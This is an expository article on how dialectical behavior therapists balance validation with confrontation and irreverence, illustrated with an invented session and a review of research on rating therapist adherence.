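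The drunk driver example shows how forceful the manual expects confrontation to be. A therapist might tell the client that she may hurt herself or someone else if she keeps driving drunk, which is true and relevant but doesn't count as confrontation. In the model reply, the therapist says that drunk driving is going to kill her or someone else, and that "this is a serious problem that has to stop!" The facts in the two replies are almost the same. In speech, much of the difference in force would come from the therapist's voice, but in a written exchange it has to come entirely from the wording.

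Therapists who confront clients badly are usually too soft, either sounding tentative or joking along. Saying nothing can be worse. When a client has strong urges to kill herself and intends to act on them, the therapist must tell her emphatically not to.

Other treatments put more weight on what comes before the challenge. One is schema therapy, which treats longstanding patterns that began with unmet needs and uses a method called empathic confrontation. *STAT* (2024), a proposal for treating addiction with schema therapy, advises therapists to show empathy and real concern first, such as by acknowledging that a drug soothes or numbs, because the patient may otherwise retreat into avoidance. Harned and colleagues set no such order, and their reply to the drunk driver opens with the danger. The two approaches probably differ because they have different clients in mind. Someone already ashamed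 of her drinking needs to know that the therapist understands it before she can listen, but with someone who is laughing about it, a sympathetic introduction could easily sound tentative and fail.

### What irreverence is for

Linehan's 1993 manual, *Cognitive-Behavioral Treatment of Borderline Personality Disorder*, pairs irreverent communication with reciprocal communication, DBT's warm default style, in a chapter called "Stylistic Strategies: Balancing Communication". She gave about twenty pages to the warm style and six to the irreverent one. She is usually said to have borrowed irreverence from Carl Whitaker, an American family therapist known for blunt and absurd remarks.

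Irreverence is a style, so a therapist can use it to deliver almost any of the other strategies. It doesn't have to be funny. A table of DBT strategies published by the medical news site MDedge lists a matter-of-fact manner among the irreverent ones, and a calm, practical answer can startle someone who expected alarm.

According to Edwards-Powell, irreverence should get the client's attention, shift her emotional response, and get her to see a different point of view. In their manual, Harned and colleagues reserve it for when there is evidence that client and therapist are stuck in an unhelpful pattern of thought, emotion or behavior and that other strategies are not working. This makes irreverence a second resort, because a therapist who opens with a wisecrack has no evidence yet that a plainer reply would fail.

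In a hypothetical case of a client who is stuck, she has promised for six weeks to send one job application, and each week she explains that nobody would hire her. The therapist says why she would feel that way and suggests a smaller step, and she agrees without enthusiasm. Today she adds that she might as well quit therapy. The therapist has said nothing wrong, but the client can now predict each reply and has an answer ready. An unexpected reply would leave her without a prepared answer, which Linehan spoke of as getting the client to jump the track.

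The forms below come from Edwards-Powell's slides and the checklist manual, and the replies are invented.

| Form | What the therapist does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calling the bluff | Takes a threat or refusal at face value | "All right. Should we use today to find you another therapist?" |
| Unexpected framing | Restates her point in a way she did not intend | "So you've turned yourself down on behalf of forty companies." |
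| Plunging in "where angels fear to tread" | Says what both have been avoiding | "I don't think you're going to send it. I think we've both known that for a month." |
| Deadpan | Answers a dramatic statement flatly | "They certainly won't hire you if they've never heard of you." |
| Varied intensity | Abruptly changes volume, pace or energy | After half an hour of quiet talk: "Right! Laptop out!" |
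| Claimed omnipotence | Claims to know best | "I'm right about this. Send it, and next week you can tell me how wrong I was." |
| Claimed impotence | Claims to have nothing left to offer | "I'm out of ideas. What do you suggest?" |

The last two have opposite effects. A therapist who claims to know best gives a hopeless client some certainty and takes responsibility for the plan, while one who claims to know nothing hands the responsibility back to her. Which is more useful depends on why she is stuck. A client who has been waiting for the therapist to fix things may need that responsibility back, while one who is exhausted by her own doubts may do better with a therapist who claims to know best.

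Several of these forms work only when they contrast with the client's manner. A deadpan answer surprises someone who is speaking dramatically, but would hardly register with someone who is flat and withdrawn. A therapist's tone of voice can work by contrast too. *Emotion Talk in Psychotherapy* (2026), a review of studies that analyze therapy conversations in detail, describes therapists who restated a client's point with higher pitch, greater loudness or a sudden change of intonation, out of step with the client's speech. The review classes both this and open questioning as ways of challenging the client's emotion. The challenge can be in the voice alone, so a transcript of the words would not show it.

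Calling the bluff is probably the riskiest form, because the therapist offers something that the client is supposed to refuse. If she really wants to leave, she may accept. Even if she was bluffing, having to back down can be humiliating. Linehan therefore wanted the therapist to follow the bluff with a safety net, such as "Or you could give it two more weeks and fire me then." Linehan thought a timid therapist offers the net too soon for the bluff to have any effect, and an angry one forgets it. A therapist couldn't safely respond to a suicide threat this way, because the client could die if the therapist misjudged it.

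### Sarcasm, anger and the need for warmth

A therapist can fail the irreverence item by being mean-spirited or sarcastic. Suppose the therapist tells the client with the unsent application, "Another productive week, I see." The remark is unexpected and may get her attention, but it mocks her and offers no other way to see her situation. The comment about forty companies challenges her assumption that everyone else shares her verdict. The difference is small, though, and a client who is already ashamed may hear mockery in both remarks.

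*Irony detection in patients with borderline personality disorder* (2022) gives some experimental reason to worry about this. It found that people with BPD were impaired at recognizing irony, and that their borderline symptoms explained the impairment. Earlier research had found that their understanding of metaphor was intact, so the researchers concluded that the difficulty was in working out what the speaker intended, not in figurative language generally. They suggest that a patient who misses the irony may feel excluded, and that the misunderstanding may even rupture the relationship with the therapist. The possible rupture is an inference, because the experiment tested how people understood remarks, not what happened in their therapy.

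The finding counts against sarcasm, and it should also make therapists careful with the approved forms of irreverence. Therapists who call a bluff or claim to be out of ideas don't quite mean what they say either. If the client has trouble reading the intention from the words, she will probably rely on what she already knows about the therapist. A client who has months of evidence that her therapist likes her and wants her to succeed can take "I'm out of ideas" as a nudge, but if a stranger said it, she might think the stranger had given up on her.

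This is a good reason for Edwards-Powell's rule that irreverence be genuine and built on compassion, care and warmth. Warmth also makes a blunt remark more surprising, because patients come to expect bluntness from a therapist who is always blunt. Some therapists who work with teenagers, however, use irreverence even at a first meeting, because it shows a wary adolescent that they are unlike the last therapist. They still need to convey warmth, but they have to do it quickly. That may be hard, because patients with BPD in the irony experiment also took praising remarks as less praising than intended.

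Six weeks of the same conversation frustrate the therapist as well as the client, so the therapist is often annoyed at the moments that call for irreverence. Wanting to say something sharp is then poor evidence that the client needs to hear it. Edwards-Powell warns that therapists' emotional reactions can mislead them about a client's motives. For example, a therapist may feel manipulated by a client who is only desperate.

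### Aversive consequences

The sharpest form of pressure is punishment in the behaviorist sense, which means responding to a particular behavior with something the client dislikes so that the behavior becomes less likely. The therapist might noticeably withdraw warmth or tell the client that her behavior is disappointing. A more formal version is the "therapy vacation", in which the therapist suspends treatment until the client changes a specified behavior. Interrupting a client or pressing her to try something new may be unpleasant, but it is punishment only if the therapist is clearly using it to reduce a specific behavior.

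Harned and colleagues allow the therapist to add an unpleasant consequence only when two conditions hold. The therapist must have no control over the rewards that keep the behavior going, and the behavior must be interfering with everything adaptive, so that there is nothing better to reward. For instance, if physical relief keeps a client's self-harm going, the therapist can respond by reducing contact, provided the self-harm also leaves no adaptive behavior to reward. When ignoring the behavior or rewarding an alternative would work, the therapist should do that instead.

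The manual's example of excess is a therapist who impulsively puts a client on a therapy vacation without first saying what has to change or giving her a reasonable chance to change it. A therapist can also err in the other direction by laughing along with a client's funny story about problematic drug use and so rewarding it, perhaps without noticing.

Withdrawn warmth is especially hard to judge from outside. A therapist fails the checklist's item on warmth by showing irritation or being cool toward a client in general, but not by being cool on purpose in response to a specific behavior. General and deliberate coolness could look identical in a short excerpt. Withdrawing warmth also works only if the therapist has been warm and the client values that warmth.

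If a client's behavior is seriously affecting the therapist, the therapist is supposed to say so, in the form "When you do X, I feel Y." Edwards-Powell presents this candor as teaching the client how not to lose her therapist or burn the therapist out. But expressing disappointment is also the manual's example of an aversive consequence, so the V6 reply to the woman who turned back at the door of her skills group can both validate her and punish her for leaving.

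### Can confrontation validate?

Edwards-Powell counts confrontation as part of validation and describes it as "equal to hearing the truth". She also lists radical genuineness, Linehan's V6, as a form of irreverence. So on her account, the most complete form of acceptance overlaps with irreverence, the bluntest way of asking for change.

Edwards-Powell argues that holding back the truth treats the client as unable to cope. Telling a client plainly that she is about to wreck another friendship, by contrast, assumes that she can hear it and act on it, as one would assume of a friend. Linehan saw her clients as both fragile and not fragile, and she directed irreverence at the part of them that was not fragile. The MDedge table counts "communicating belief in the patient" as a validation strategy, and telling someone she could do better usually implies that she hasn't yet.

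A therapist who confronts a client assumes she can take in what is said. Validation has to be true, and if the client is panicking or too dissociated to follow, the therapist is crediting her with an ability she lacks at that moment. The same words might be accurate and useful ten minutes later.

A harsh therapist can also use this argument as an excuse. Almost any hurtful remark can pass for honesty, and if the client protests, the therapist can say that she needed to hear it or that sparing her would have been condescending. The therapist then no longer treats the client's pain as evidence of a mistake, which would bring back the problem that DBT began with.

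DBT's other rules limit this but don't remove it. The therapist needs a specific reason to confront a client, such as a danger the client is laughing off, and wanting to be frank isn't enough. The therapist also has to describe what the client did without judging her for it. V6 itself sets a limit, because the therapist is supposed to behave roughly as with friends, and contempt usually ends friendships. But the therapist has to decide whether a remark is frank or contemptuous, often while annoyed, so it helps to have a consultation team that can disagree.

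At most, then, the argument gives a therapist a reason not to hide a truth the client needs, but no reason to choose the cruelest wording. One therapist might tell a client who has missed four sessions, "You've missed four sessions, and I can't help you if you're not here. I want you here." Another might say, "You've missed four sessions, so obviously you don't want to get better." Both are blunt, but the second therapist has guessed at the client's motives and presented the guess as fact.

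## How does a DBT therapist decide what to do next?

A client who has missed four sessions may need her therapist to say so bluntly, or she may first need to hear that the therapist understands why she stayed away. Linehan described when a client needs more validation for a given amount of pressure, and gave therapists a rule for switching between the two during a conversation.

### How much validation

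Linehan told therapists to validate more when therapy is in its early stages, when the client is under outside stress, when the topic is sensitive, and when the client tends to withdraw. A new client has little evidence yet that the therapist is on her side, so she is likely to hear a suggestion as criticism. A client going through a divorce has less strength left for a hard session. A client who withdraws may stop talking or stop coming, which gives the therapist no chance to repair the damage from pushing too hard.

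Therapists can validate less with clients who stay engaged even when they feel attacked. A client who shouts that her therapist has no idea what her life is like, but keeps arguing about the plan, is still working on it.

A DBT therapist keeps pushing for change even when offering more validation. Koerner describes Mark, an anxious and often depressed programmer who missed therapy sessions both when his therapists pushed him too hard and when they stopped pushing. He probably needed a lot of validation along with small but steady pressure to change.

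What the therapist does next depends on the situation as well as the client. Harned and colleagues contrast a client who is seriously disrupting her own therapy with one who is grieving for a friend. The therapist may lean heavily toward change with the first and toward acceptance with the second, and both sessions can be balanced.

Therapists find out about some mistakes sooner than others. The Hospitalist's *Balanced therapy*, which Linehan wrote with the psychologist Anthony DuBose, illustrates this with Ms. K, who has a difficult boss. In one version, the therapist goes straight to what she could do about him, and she gets upset and objects that the therapist doesn't understand. In the other, the therapist listens warmly and suggests nothing. She likes this, but quits therapy after several sessions. A therapist who corrected only the mistakes that clients complained about immediately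 would gradually come to listen without suggesting anything.

### When to switch

Linehan's rule for a single conversation is to press for change until the client is about to be overwhelmed by feeling invalidated, then validate at once. As soon as the validation registers, the therapist resumes pressing. If the client is very sensitive, the therapist may have to alternate between pressing and validating phrase by phrase.

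Suppose a client is rehearsing a call to her landlord. The therapist might say, "It's a horrible call to make. Give me your first line." She mumbles it, and the therapist replies, "Of course your voice shook, he's threatened you before. Again, and louder." The therapist acknowledges how hard the task is with each demand, but only in a few words, so the rehearsal barely pauses.

The rule has the therapist switch to validation just before the client is overwhelmed because she can't learn much afterward. The Hospitalist explains that pressure to change sets off intense emotion in these clients, which impairs learning. They feel out of control and try to regain control, sometimes over the therapist, and the two end up competing instead of working together. Koerner writes that skillful validation reduces the physical arousal that invalidation normally causes. If so, a validating sentence at the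 right moment lets the therapist keep working for another minute or two.

A therapist can also switch to validation too early. If the therapist offers comfort as soon as the client frowns, neither of them finds out whether the client could have managed the next step. Continuing to validate after the client has taken it in is also a mistake, because it can reward avoidance.

### Choosing what to press on

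The target hierarchy largely determines what the therapist should press for, which the switching rule doesn't cover. To apply the hierarchy, the therapist uses a diary card on which the client records each day's suicidal thoughts, urges to self-harm, drug use and emotions. In Rizvi and Rasol's interview, Rizvi describes going over the card in the first few minutes of a session. If a client's suicidal thoughts were at 1 or 2 out of 5 for most of the week but reached 4 on Thursday, the therapist will want to know what happened that day. Leaving the card blank counts as behavior that interferes with therapy, so it goes on the agenda too.

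The most important problem doesn't have to come first or take up the most time. Koerner judges the choice by how much progress the therapist can get from each exchange, given what matters most, what the client can manage and how many minutes are left. But the therapist still has to leave time for the most important problem. Harned and colleagues fail a therapist who spends almost the whole session on the client's argument with a friend when the client has missed three skills groups in a row.

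A DBT therapist uses the client's own goals to justify pressure for change. Koerner advises therapists to explain often why a task is necessary for what the client wants, and exactly how the client can do it while upset. For example, the therapist's demand "You need to go to group" becomes partly the client's own when rephrased as "You want to keep this job, and group is where you learn to talk to your manager."

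The choice also depends on what reinforces the particular client. One client may be best rewarded for a hard ten minutes by the therapist's obvious pleasure, while another may find that embarrassing and much prefer to move on to what she came to discuss. Rizvi's promise of time to discuss the fight with the friend is the second kind of reward.

### Dialectical strategies

Sometimes the therapist and client each defend one side of a question, and more pressure or more validation only makes them repeat themselves. DBT has dialectical strategies for this. Teaching slides from NEABPD (2012), an education group for borderline personality disorder, describe the attitude behind these strategies as holding both sides of every polarity and looking hard for what is missing from one's own view as well as the other person's.

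The simplest technique is the both-and statement. In an example from Harned and colleagues, the therapist tells a client that filling in her diary card brings up painful feelings she would rather avoid, and that it also helps the two of them understand what causes those feelings. The two halves of the statement must be in tension. Telling a client that she feels intense sadness and intense fear doesn't count, because nobody would expect one feeling to rule out the other.

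When the therapist and client have already taken opposing sides, the therapist points this out and looks for a synthesis. Koerner's example is a client who wants to die. Arguing for life may lead her to argue for death, so the therapist instead agrees that her life is unbearable as it is and that she needs a way out, and offers therapy as a different one. Koerner adds that a client who says aloud that she wants to die, rather than killing herself in secret, is also showing some wish to live. Both wishes are real, so the synthesis acknowledges both in full rather than settling on a weaker wish to die.

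Therapists also ask what everyone has left out. In another of Koerner's examples, a therapist is exasperated with a client who, after six weeks of attending only occasionally, casually left a message about a suicide attempt. One member of the consultation team wonders whether the therapist had taught her to send stronger signals by ignoring her milder ones. Another asks whether the team's own impatience had kept the therapist from seeking help sooner.

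Therapists use other strategies to move a client from a fixed position. One is devil's advocate, which they also use to get a commitment. In extending, the therapist takes a statement more seriously than the client meant it, which is close to calling her bluff. In "making lemonade," the therapist treats a setback, such as a quarrel with a roommate, as a chance to practice this week's skill. A metaphor can let a client consider her situation without first admitting anything about herself.

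Linehan also wanted therapists to keep moving, and The Hospitalist lists "moving with speed and flow" among the dialectical strategies. A therapist who changes approach quickly and confidently gives the client less time to become fixed in her position than one who hesitates over each change.

### A session with Dana

In this invented session, Dana has been in DBT for four months. She has lost two jobs after arguments with managers and wants to keep her current one. At the last skills group she attended, she burst into tears when another member corrected her, and she has since missed three in a row. Under Linehan's standard rules, missing a fourth would end her treatment. Her diary card shows no self-harm and no unusual urges this week, so the missed groups are the highest-priority target. The therapist has just brought them up.

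| Dana | Therapist | Cue | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Grinning: "Three in a row. Do I get a loyalty card?" | 2. "I'm not laughing, Dana. You came here to stop losing jobs, and you're skipping the class that teaches you how. It has to stop." | She jokes about a serious problem | Direct confrontation, tied to her goal |
| 3. Staring at the floor: "I know. I'm pathetic. Normal people just turn up." | 4. "You cried in front of the whole class. Anyone would dread going back." Dana looks up. "So take me through Tuesday. When did you decide not to go?" | Shame is taking over; then she looks up | V5 validation, then a return to change through chain analysis |
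| 5. "I had my coat on. Then I pictured them all staring at me, and I took it off again." | 6. "So that picture is what stopped you. What could you do next Tuesday when it comes back?" | She has found the step where things went wrong and is calm enough to think | Generating solutions |
| 7. "Text someone from group? No, they'd think I'm needy. Turn up late? Then they'd really stare. It's the same as last week. I can't." | 8. "Then maybe you should drop the class. You'd never have to face those people again. What would be wrong with that?" | She rejects every solution, as she did last week | Devil's advocate, in an irreverent style |
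| 9. Half laughing: "I'd get fired again, that's what. Fine. I could do it if I sat by the door." | 10. "So you dread that room, and you need what they teach in it. Message the group leader now and ask for that seat. Then tell me whether you'll go, and we'll work out what could still stop you." | She has argued for going and found her own solution | Both-and statement, new behavior in session, commitment and troubleshooting |

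In turn 4, the therapist applies Linehan's switching rule twice within a few seconds, validating in response to Dana's shame and stopping when she glances up. If Dana had kept staring at the floor, the therapist would have said more about why anyone would dread that room before asking about Tuesday. The therapist also chooses to validate Dana's shame at staying away rather than her claim that she is pathetic, because only validating the shame could be both kind and true.

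It's easy to push too hard or console too much at this point. If the therapist had answered turn 3 with "Then why don't you turn up?", Dana might well have shut down, or missed the next individual session too. If the therapist had spent ten minutes consoling her, she would have felt better but still had no plan for Tuesday. If Dana often calls herself pathetic when a conversation gets difficult, the therapist would also need to consider whether sympathy keeps her doing it.

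The therapist takes the biggest risk with the question in turn 8, because Dana might answer that she'll drop the class. The therapist would then have to say plainly that the question was meant to make her think and that dropping out would be a bad idea. The question has a fair chance of working because Dana has already shown that she cares about her job and the therapist has just shown some understanding of her dread. If the therapist had asked it earlier, at any point from turn 2 onward, it would have sounded like an offer to let her go.

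In turn 10, the therapist gets Dana to write the message herself. DBT calls this consultation to the client, and Harned and colleagues make it the therapist's default way of dealing with other professionals. Speaking to the group leader would have taken the therapist less time, but Dana needs practice at asking for things, particularly if her next request is to her manager. If Dana were in immediate danger, the short-term result would matter more and the therapist might intervene.

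### Where the rules run out

Linehan gave no rule or numerical ratio for how much validation is enough, and it isn't clear what a therapist would count. In Dana's session, one sentence of V5 did more than several minutes of attentive nodding might have, so counting statements or minutes would mislead. A therapist can use "more validation early in therapy" to decide which way to adjust, but only if they already have some idea of where to start.

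The therapist also has to interpret the cues, because the switching rule depends on noticing that a client is about to be overwhelmed, and some clients hide it well. Koerner calls this apparent competence. A client says "That really bothered me" in a flat, ordinary voice, and her therapist concludes that she is basically fine. But the client has learned to hide her feelings so thoroughly that saying anything feels to her like screaming. With such a client, a therapist who waits for visible distress will switch too late.

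Dana's joke is another example. In the table, the joke counts as a sign that she isn't taking the problem seriously, which calls for confrontation. But her shame in turn 3 suggests she may have been ashamed all along and joking to hide it. A therapist who read it this way might have said, "I wonder if it's easier to joke than to tell me how bad it's been," which is V3. Both replies follow DBT's rules, and the right one depends on what Dana was feeling when she grinned, which someone who had known her for four months would have a better chance of guessing.

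Knowing when validation has registered is just as difficult. The therapist could see Dana look up and change direction mid-turn. In a written conversation, the therapist would have to either send the validating sentence alone and wait for an answer, or add the question without knowing whether Dana was ready for it.

The phrase-by-phrase version of Linehan's rule is also in some tension with how Harned and colleagues score balance, because they fail a therapist who alternates between strategies rapidly and chaotically. The therapist in the landlord rehearsal also alternates rapidly, but each change responds to something the client has just done. A therapist who switches between sympathy and scolding out of nervousness might produce a similar transcript, so an observer has to look at what prompted each change to tell the two apart.

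Linehan warned therapists against worrying too much about timing, because doing so treats the client as fragile. If a therapist studies the client's face before each sentence and softens the sentence when she blinks, she can see that the therapist thinks she might break. That fails V6 even if the timing is accurate. The warning conflicts somewhat with the rule that a therapist should spot the moment just before a client is overwhelmed. A therapist can follow both by paying close attention but acting without hesitating, and by accepting that some attempts will be badly timed. A therapist who has pressed too hard can usually say so and validate the client's reaction, which also shows her how to repair a mistake.

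### Protocol or principles?

Clinicians describe DBT both as a protocol, with rules therapists can follow, and as a set of principles they can learn only by practicing under supervision.

A DBT therapist follows a good deal of protocol. Of the 26 items in Harned and colleagues' checklist, a therapist must carry out 11 in every session and two more after the initial commitment phase. The other 13 have if-then rules. The rule for suicidal behavior applies if a client has harmed herself since the last session or her urges have risen by three points or more on the diary card. The therapist must then assess what happened, work on preventing it, get a commitment to a plan and ask what could derail the plan. A therapist who leaves out any of the four fails the item. Koerner compares these procedures to those of an emergency room, which let people act together when a situation is urgent and uncertain.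 Rizvi calls Linehan's manual "practically perfect" because it includes everything.

Yet Harned and colleagues also call DBT "a principle-based treatment" and say their examples illustrate what a therapist could do. Even their numerical rule has an exception, since a rating of 2 may call for the full suicide procedure if the client has reported only zeros for months. Gillian and colleagues contrast DBT more sharply with protocol-driven treatments, in which the manual prescribes what to do in each session. They say a DBT therapist has to understand the principles and combine them on the spot. A script for each session would not work well for clients who come in with panic attacks one week, binge eating the next and a suicidal crisis the week after.

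Gillian and colleagues report that Linehan often borrowed a line from the naturalist James Audubon, "When the bird and the book disagree, always follow the bird." They take this to mean that therapists should attend to their own emotions and briefly let go of the technical guide. Their case shows what this might involve. Michael Marks, a doctoral student, was treating a woman he calls Jane, who at one point had missed three of four groups. Marks had already told his consultation team how frustrated and inadequate he felt, and the team had validated him and helped him work on the problem. He then became more open with Jane and told her that he had always felt kept at a distance. He used his own reaction to raise a problem between them that a list of missed groups would not have shown, rather than confronting Jane the way Dana's therapist confronted Dana.

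"Follow the bird" is risky advice for a therapist who is annoyed or frightened. Gillian and colleagues write that new therapists may hide behind technique or become so involved that they feel excessively responsible for the patient. Either can feel to the therapist like responding to the client, so the advice depends on other people who can question the therapist's impressions. Rizvi, after 25 years of practice, calls DBT "a lifelong practice" and says this is why therapists have a consultation team.

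Koerner explains that a longer rulebook would not be enough because clinical work presents a nearly infinite number of if-then circumstances, and several sets of principles usually apply at once. In turn 3, Dana's therapist has a second or two to consider Dana's shame, her goals, the target hierarchy and what sympathy might reinforce. Koerner recalls that people who watched Linehan's early demonstrations told her that she was gifted and that nobody else could do what she did. Hundreds of therapists have since learned to do it, which Koerner attributes to practice.

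That history counts against the idea that the balance depends on Linehan's personality, but it doesn't show how much of the balance could be written down. Therapists learn from the manual and supervision together. The Hospitalist recommends two weeks of intensive instruction with case consultation, plus several months of advice from an experienced DBT clinician. Marks's clinic recorded his sessions and gave him individual supervision, group supervision and a consultation team. Gillian and colleagues cite research in which clients at that clinic did about as well as those in large trials of DBT. Students can evidently learn the treatment, but they get so much help at once that no one can tell which part taught them when to press for change.

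The protocol is most explicit about what a therapist must include, especially when a client's life is at risk, and least explicit about timing and wording. For example, a supervisor who listened to Dana's session could argue, based on what Dana had said the week before, that the therapist played devil's advocate a minute too soon. Another supervisor might disagree, and both could use Linehan's rules to support their views.

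## Can observers agree that the balance was right?

Two supervisors who disagree about one moment in Dana's session might still agree that the session as a whole was good DBT. Researchers have mostly studied agreement about whole sessions. Trained raters watch or listen to a recording and score its adherence, meaning how closely it matches Linehan's manual. (Whether clients do better after adherent sessions is a separate question.)

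### The Adherence Coding Scale

The standard instrument is the DBT Adherence Coding Scale (DBT ACS), which Linehan and her colleague Kathryn Korslund wrote in 2003. Its 66 items cover 12 categories of strategy and yield a global score between 1 and 5. *Predicting dropout in outpatient dialectical behavior therapy* explains that a score above 4.0 represents adherence and a lower score indicates that the therapist needs consultation or supervision.

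Harned, Korslund and colleagues (2021), in *The Dialectical Behavior Therapy Adherence Coding Scale (DBT ACS)*, analyzed scores for 1,271 individual sessions and 180 group sessions from six clinical trials. Agreement between raters was .93, expressed as an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). In simplified form, an ICC is a ratio:

ICC = variance between sessions / (variance between sessions + variance due to raters and error)

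The ratio is close to 1 if raters give each session nearly the same score, and close to 0 if a session's score depends mostly on who rated it. It also depends on how much the sessions really differ, so two raters who are never more than a point apart can have a low ICC if all the sessions deserve about the same score.

The items had an internal consistency of .81, which means that sessions scoring well on some items tended to score well on others. A single factor fitted the scores acceptably, so combining them into one number is reasonable. But a therapist who pushed too hard and one who never pushed could both score 3.8, so the combined score can't show which way a therapist erred.

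The DBT ACS distinguished DBT from another treatment, and research therapists from community therapists. Within DBT, scores differ little between sessions. *Therapist Adherence to Dialectical Behavior Therapy in Routine Practice* (2024) covers 158 sessions by 63 therapists outside universities and research settings. The average score was 3.96, with a standard deviation of 0.18, so sessions often passed or failed by a tenth of a point, and about 54% passed. Nearly all the therapists had read the manual, and on average they had attended almost 18 days of workshops.

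These therapists did best on acceptance strategies and worst on change and dialectical strategies. Dimeff and Linehan thought clients push their therapists in this direction by rewarding them for easing off. Change strategies may also be harder to learn.

One session is a weak basis for judging a therapist. Harned and Korslund's team attributed 33% of the variation in scores to differences between therapists and 15% to differences between patients. That leaves about half for measurement error and differences between sessions. They calculated that a dependable score requires 5 sessions for a patient and 9 to 15 for a therapist.

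### The 26-item checklist

Few clinics can afford to have specialists score 66 items. In *Development and Evaluation of a Pragmatic Measure of Adherence*, Harned, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) present a shorter checklist, the DBT AC-I. They used the same 1,271 sessions to select items statistically, then revised the wording after feedback from 33 people similar to its intended users. Anyone can read the checklist's manual, but researchers have to request the longer scale from the University of Washington.

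For each of the 26 items, the rater decides whether the therapist used the strategy. If so, the therapist gets a 1 for using it sufficiently and a 0 for using it insufficiently. If not, the therapist gets a 0 when the session called for the strategy and a 1 when it didn't. Thirteen of the items are conditional. A total of 23 or more counts as adherent.

Under these rules, if a session meets none of the conditions for the 13 conditional items, the therapist gets all 13 points, half the total, and needs only 10 of the other 13 to pass. This is fair to a therapist whose client has had a quiet week. But a 1 for confrontation may mean either that the therapist confronted the client well enough or that there was nothing to confront. A 1 also means only that the therapist did enough, and Harned and colleagues point out in the manual that there may still be room for improvement.

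A session can fail any three items and still count as adherent. A therapist could fail V5 by never telling the client her reactions were reasonable, V6 by treating her as fragile, and balanced style by leaning too heavily on one side. If the therapist did everything else adequately, the session would still score 23 and be rated adherent. Few sessions are likely to fail in just this way, but an adherent total doesn't guarantee that the balance was right.

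The researchers tested the checklist on 50 pairs of therapists and clients in routine practice, using two consecutive sessions from each pair. Totals from observers already trained on the DBT ACS agreed with the standard rater's at .93 and correlated at .90 with the DBT ACS global score. The cut-off of 23 correctly identified 91.1% of the sessions rated adherent on the longer DBT ACS and 80.0% of those rated non-adherent.

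If the cut-off worked equally well in the routine clinics described above, about 59 of every 100 sessions would pass, and about 9 of those 59 would be non-adherent by the longer scale. That error rate is tolerable for monitoring a clinic, but less so for deciding whether to certify an individual therapist.

These figures compare a scale with a shorter version of itself, so they show that shortening it loses little information, but not that either version measures good therapy. The observers had practiced until their DBT ACS scores matched the standard, so their agreement shows that people can learn to apply these rules in the same way. Nobody had yet tested the checklist with supervisors or colleagues who lacked that training.

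### Agreeing on items but not on totals

Therapists also rated their own sessions after reading the manual, spending about 26 minutes rating each one. Their totals barely agreed with the observers' (ICC = .09), and their scores were almost useless for telling adherent sessions from non-adherent ones. Given one randomly chosen session of each kind, the therapists' scores would rank the adherent one higher only 54% of the time, compared with 94% for trained observers' scores and 50% for guessing.

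Yet therapists and observers gave the same mark 84.2% of the time on average, with agreement on individual items ranging from 63% to 98%.

Suppose an observer gives three sessions totals of 21, 23 and 25. The therapist scores the first session three points higher and the last three points lower, and disagrees about four items in the middle session, two in each direction. The therapist's totals are then 24, 23 and 22, so the two rank the sessions in opposite order despite agreeing on 87% of the items. The actual agreement rate was 84.2%, or roughly four disagreements per session, which is more than the three items a therapist can miss and still pass.

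Two people can also agree on most items by chance. If each gave a 1 to nine items in ten at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The researchers therefore used a statistic called AC1, which subtracts some of the agreement expected by chance, and it was at least .41 for every item. But AC1 subtracts little when nearly every mark is a 1. Two people marking at random in this way would still have an AC1 of .78, which researchers would normally call good.

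Therapists' totals for their own sessions correlated at only .05 with the DBT ACS, so a steady tendency to rate themselves generously can't explain the disagreement by itself. A rater who always adds two points gives different scores but still puts the sessions in the same order. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) explains how to separate this kind of steady bias from inconsistency.

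Therapists who knew more about DBT, delivered it more adherently or had more suicidal clients rated themselves more accurately. In *An in-depth exploration of DBT therapist adherence during "bug-in-the-eye" live supervision*, Geisser followed one student therapist who was already adherent at the start and whose ratings did not differ significantly from an expert's. One therapist's similar scores can't show that therapists in general can tell their better sessions from their worse ones.

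The team that wrote the manual notes that therapists of other schools have the same trouble, partly because they have to remember the session, while an observer can watch it. The team revised the checklist and the manual after the test, so the figures are for a slightly earlier version.

### The items that carry the balance

A therapist must provide V5, V6, warmth and a balanced style in every session, but confrontation and irreverence only under certain conditions. A high agreement rate on those two can therefore be misleading. If clients give cause for confrontation in one session out of ten, two raters can agree about the nine sessions with no confrontation to judge, disagree about the tenth, and still have a 90% agreement rate.

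Harned and colleagues tell raters to consider the whole session when scoring balanced style. They set no fixed split, such as half acceptance and half change. A single score covers several pairs of opposites, including nurturing and demanding, flexibility and stability, and the warm and irreverent styles. Two raters can therefore agree on a 0 even if one thinks the therapist demanded too much and the other thinks the therapist demanded too little.

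The whole-session rule makes sense for Dana's therapist. The confrontation in turn 2 looks one-sided on its own because it contains no validation, but the therapist validates Dana's dread in turn 4, and a rater would judge the two turns together. The rule has no method for dividing the credit between them.

For a master's thesis at Rutgers University, Wong designed the DBT-Validation Level Coding Scale to record which of Linehan's six levels of validation (V1 to V6) a therapist used in a session. The scale has one item for each level and one for how the client seemed to respond. Agreement between raters was .77 for V1, .74 for V2, .62 for V3, .91 for V4, .84 for V5 and .83 for V6.

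The extremes make sense because V4 is easier to recognize than V3. A therapist using V4 has to mention the client's history or biology, which a rater can hear. To recognize V3, a rater has to decide whether the therapist put an unspoken feeling into words or only repeated what the client had already implied.

Wong also asked expert DBT clinicians whether each item captured what it was meant to, and they endorsed every item except V5. Raters could apply the V5 item consistently even though the experts did not think it captured V5 adequately. This is awkward because V5 is one of the checklist's compulsory items.

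Raters agree less when they have to judge how well a therapist did something. *Scales for assessing therapeutic adherence and competence in dialectical behaviour therapy* (Steil, Müller-Engelmann and colleagues, 2022) examines a version of DBT for post-traumatic stress disorder in patients who had been abused as children. Two psychologists independently scored 40 videotaped sessions with 14 patients, using one scale for adherence and three for competence, or skill. The first column of figures below shows how far the raters agreed on which of a patient's sessions were better, and the second shows how far they agreed on which patients received better therapy overall.

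| What the raters scored | Between one patient's sessions | Between patients |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing homework | .93 | .98 |
| Guiding the mindfulness exercise | .92 | .99 |
| Balance between change and acceptance | .38 | .99 |
| Empathy | .37 | .94 |
| Focus on validation strategies | .25 | .82 |
| Applying principles of reinforcement | .02 | .91 |

Steil and colleagues use a convention that counts agreement of .50 or lower as poor. The raters could tell whether a therapist had gone over the homework, and they agreed almost perfectly about which patients had received balanced therapy. But they agreed poorly about which of a particular patient's sessions were better balanced, and choosing between two replies is more like that comparison.

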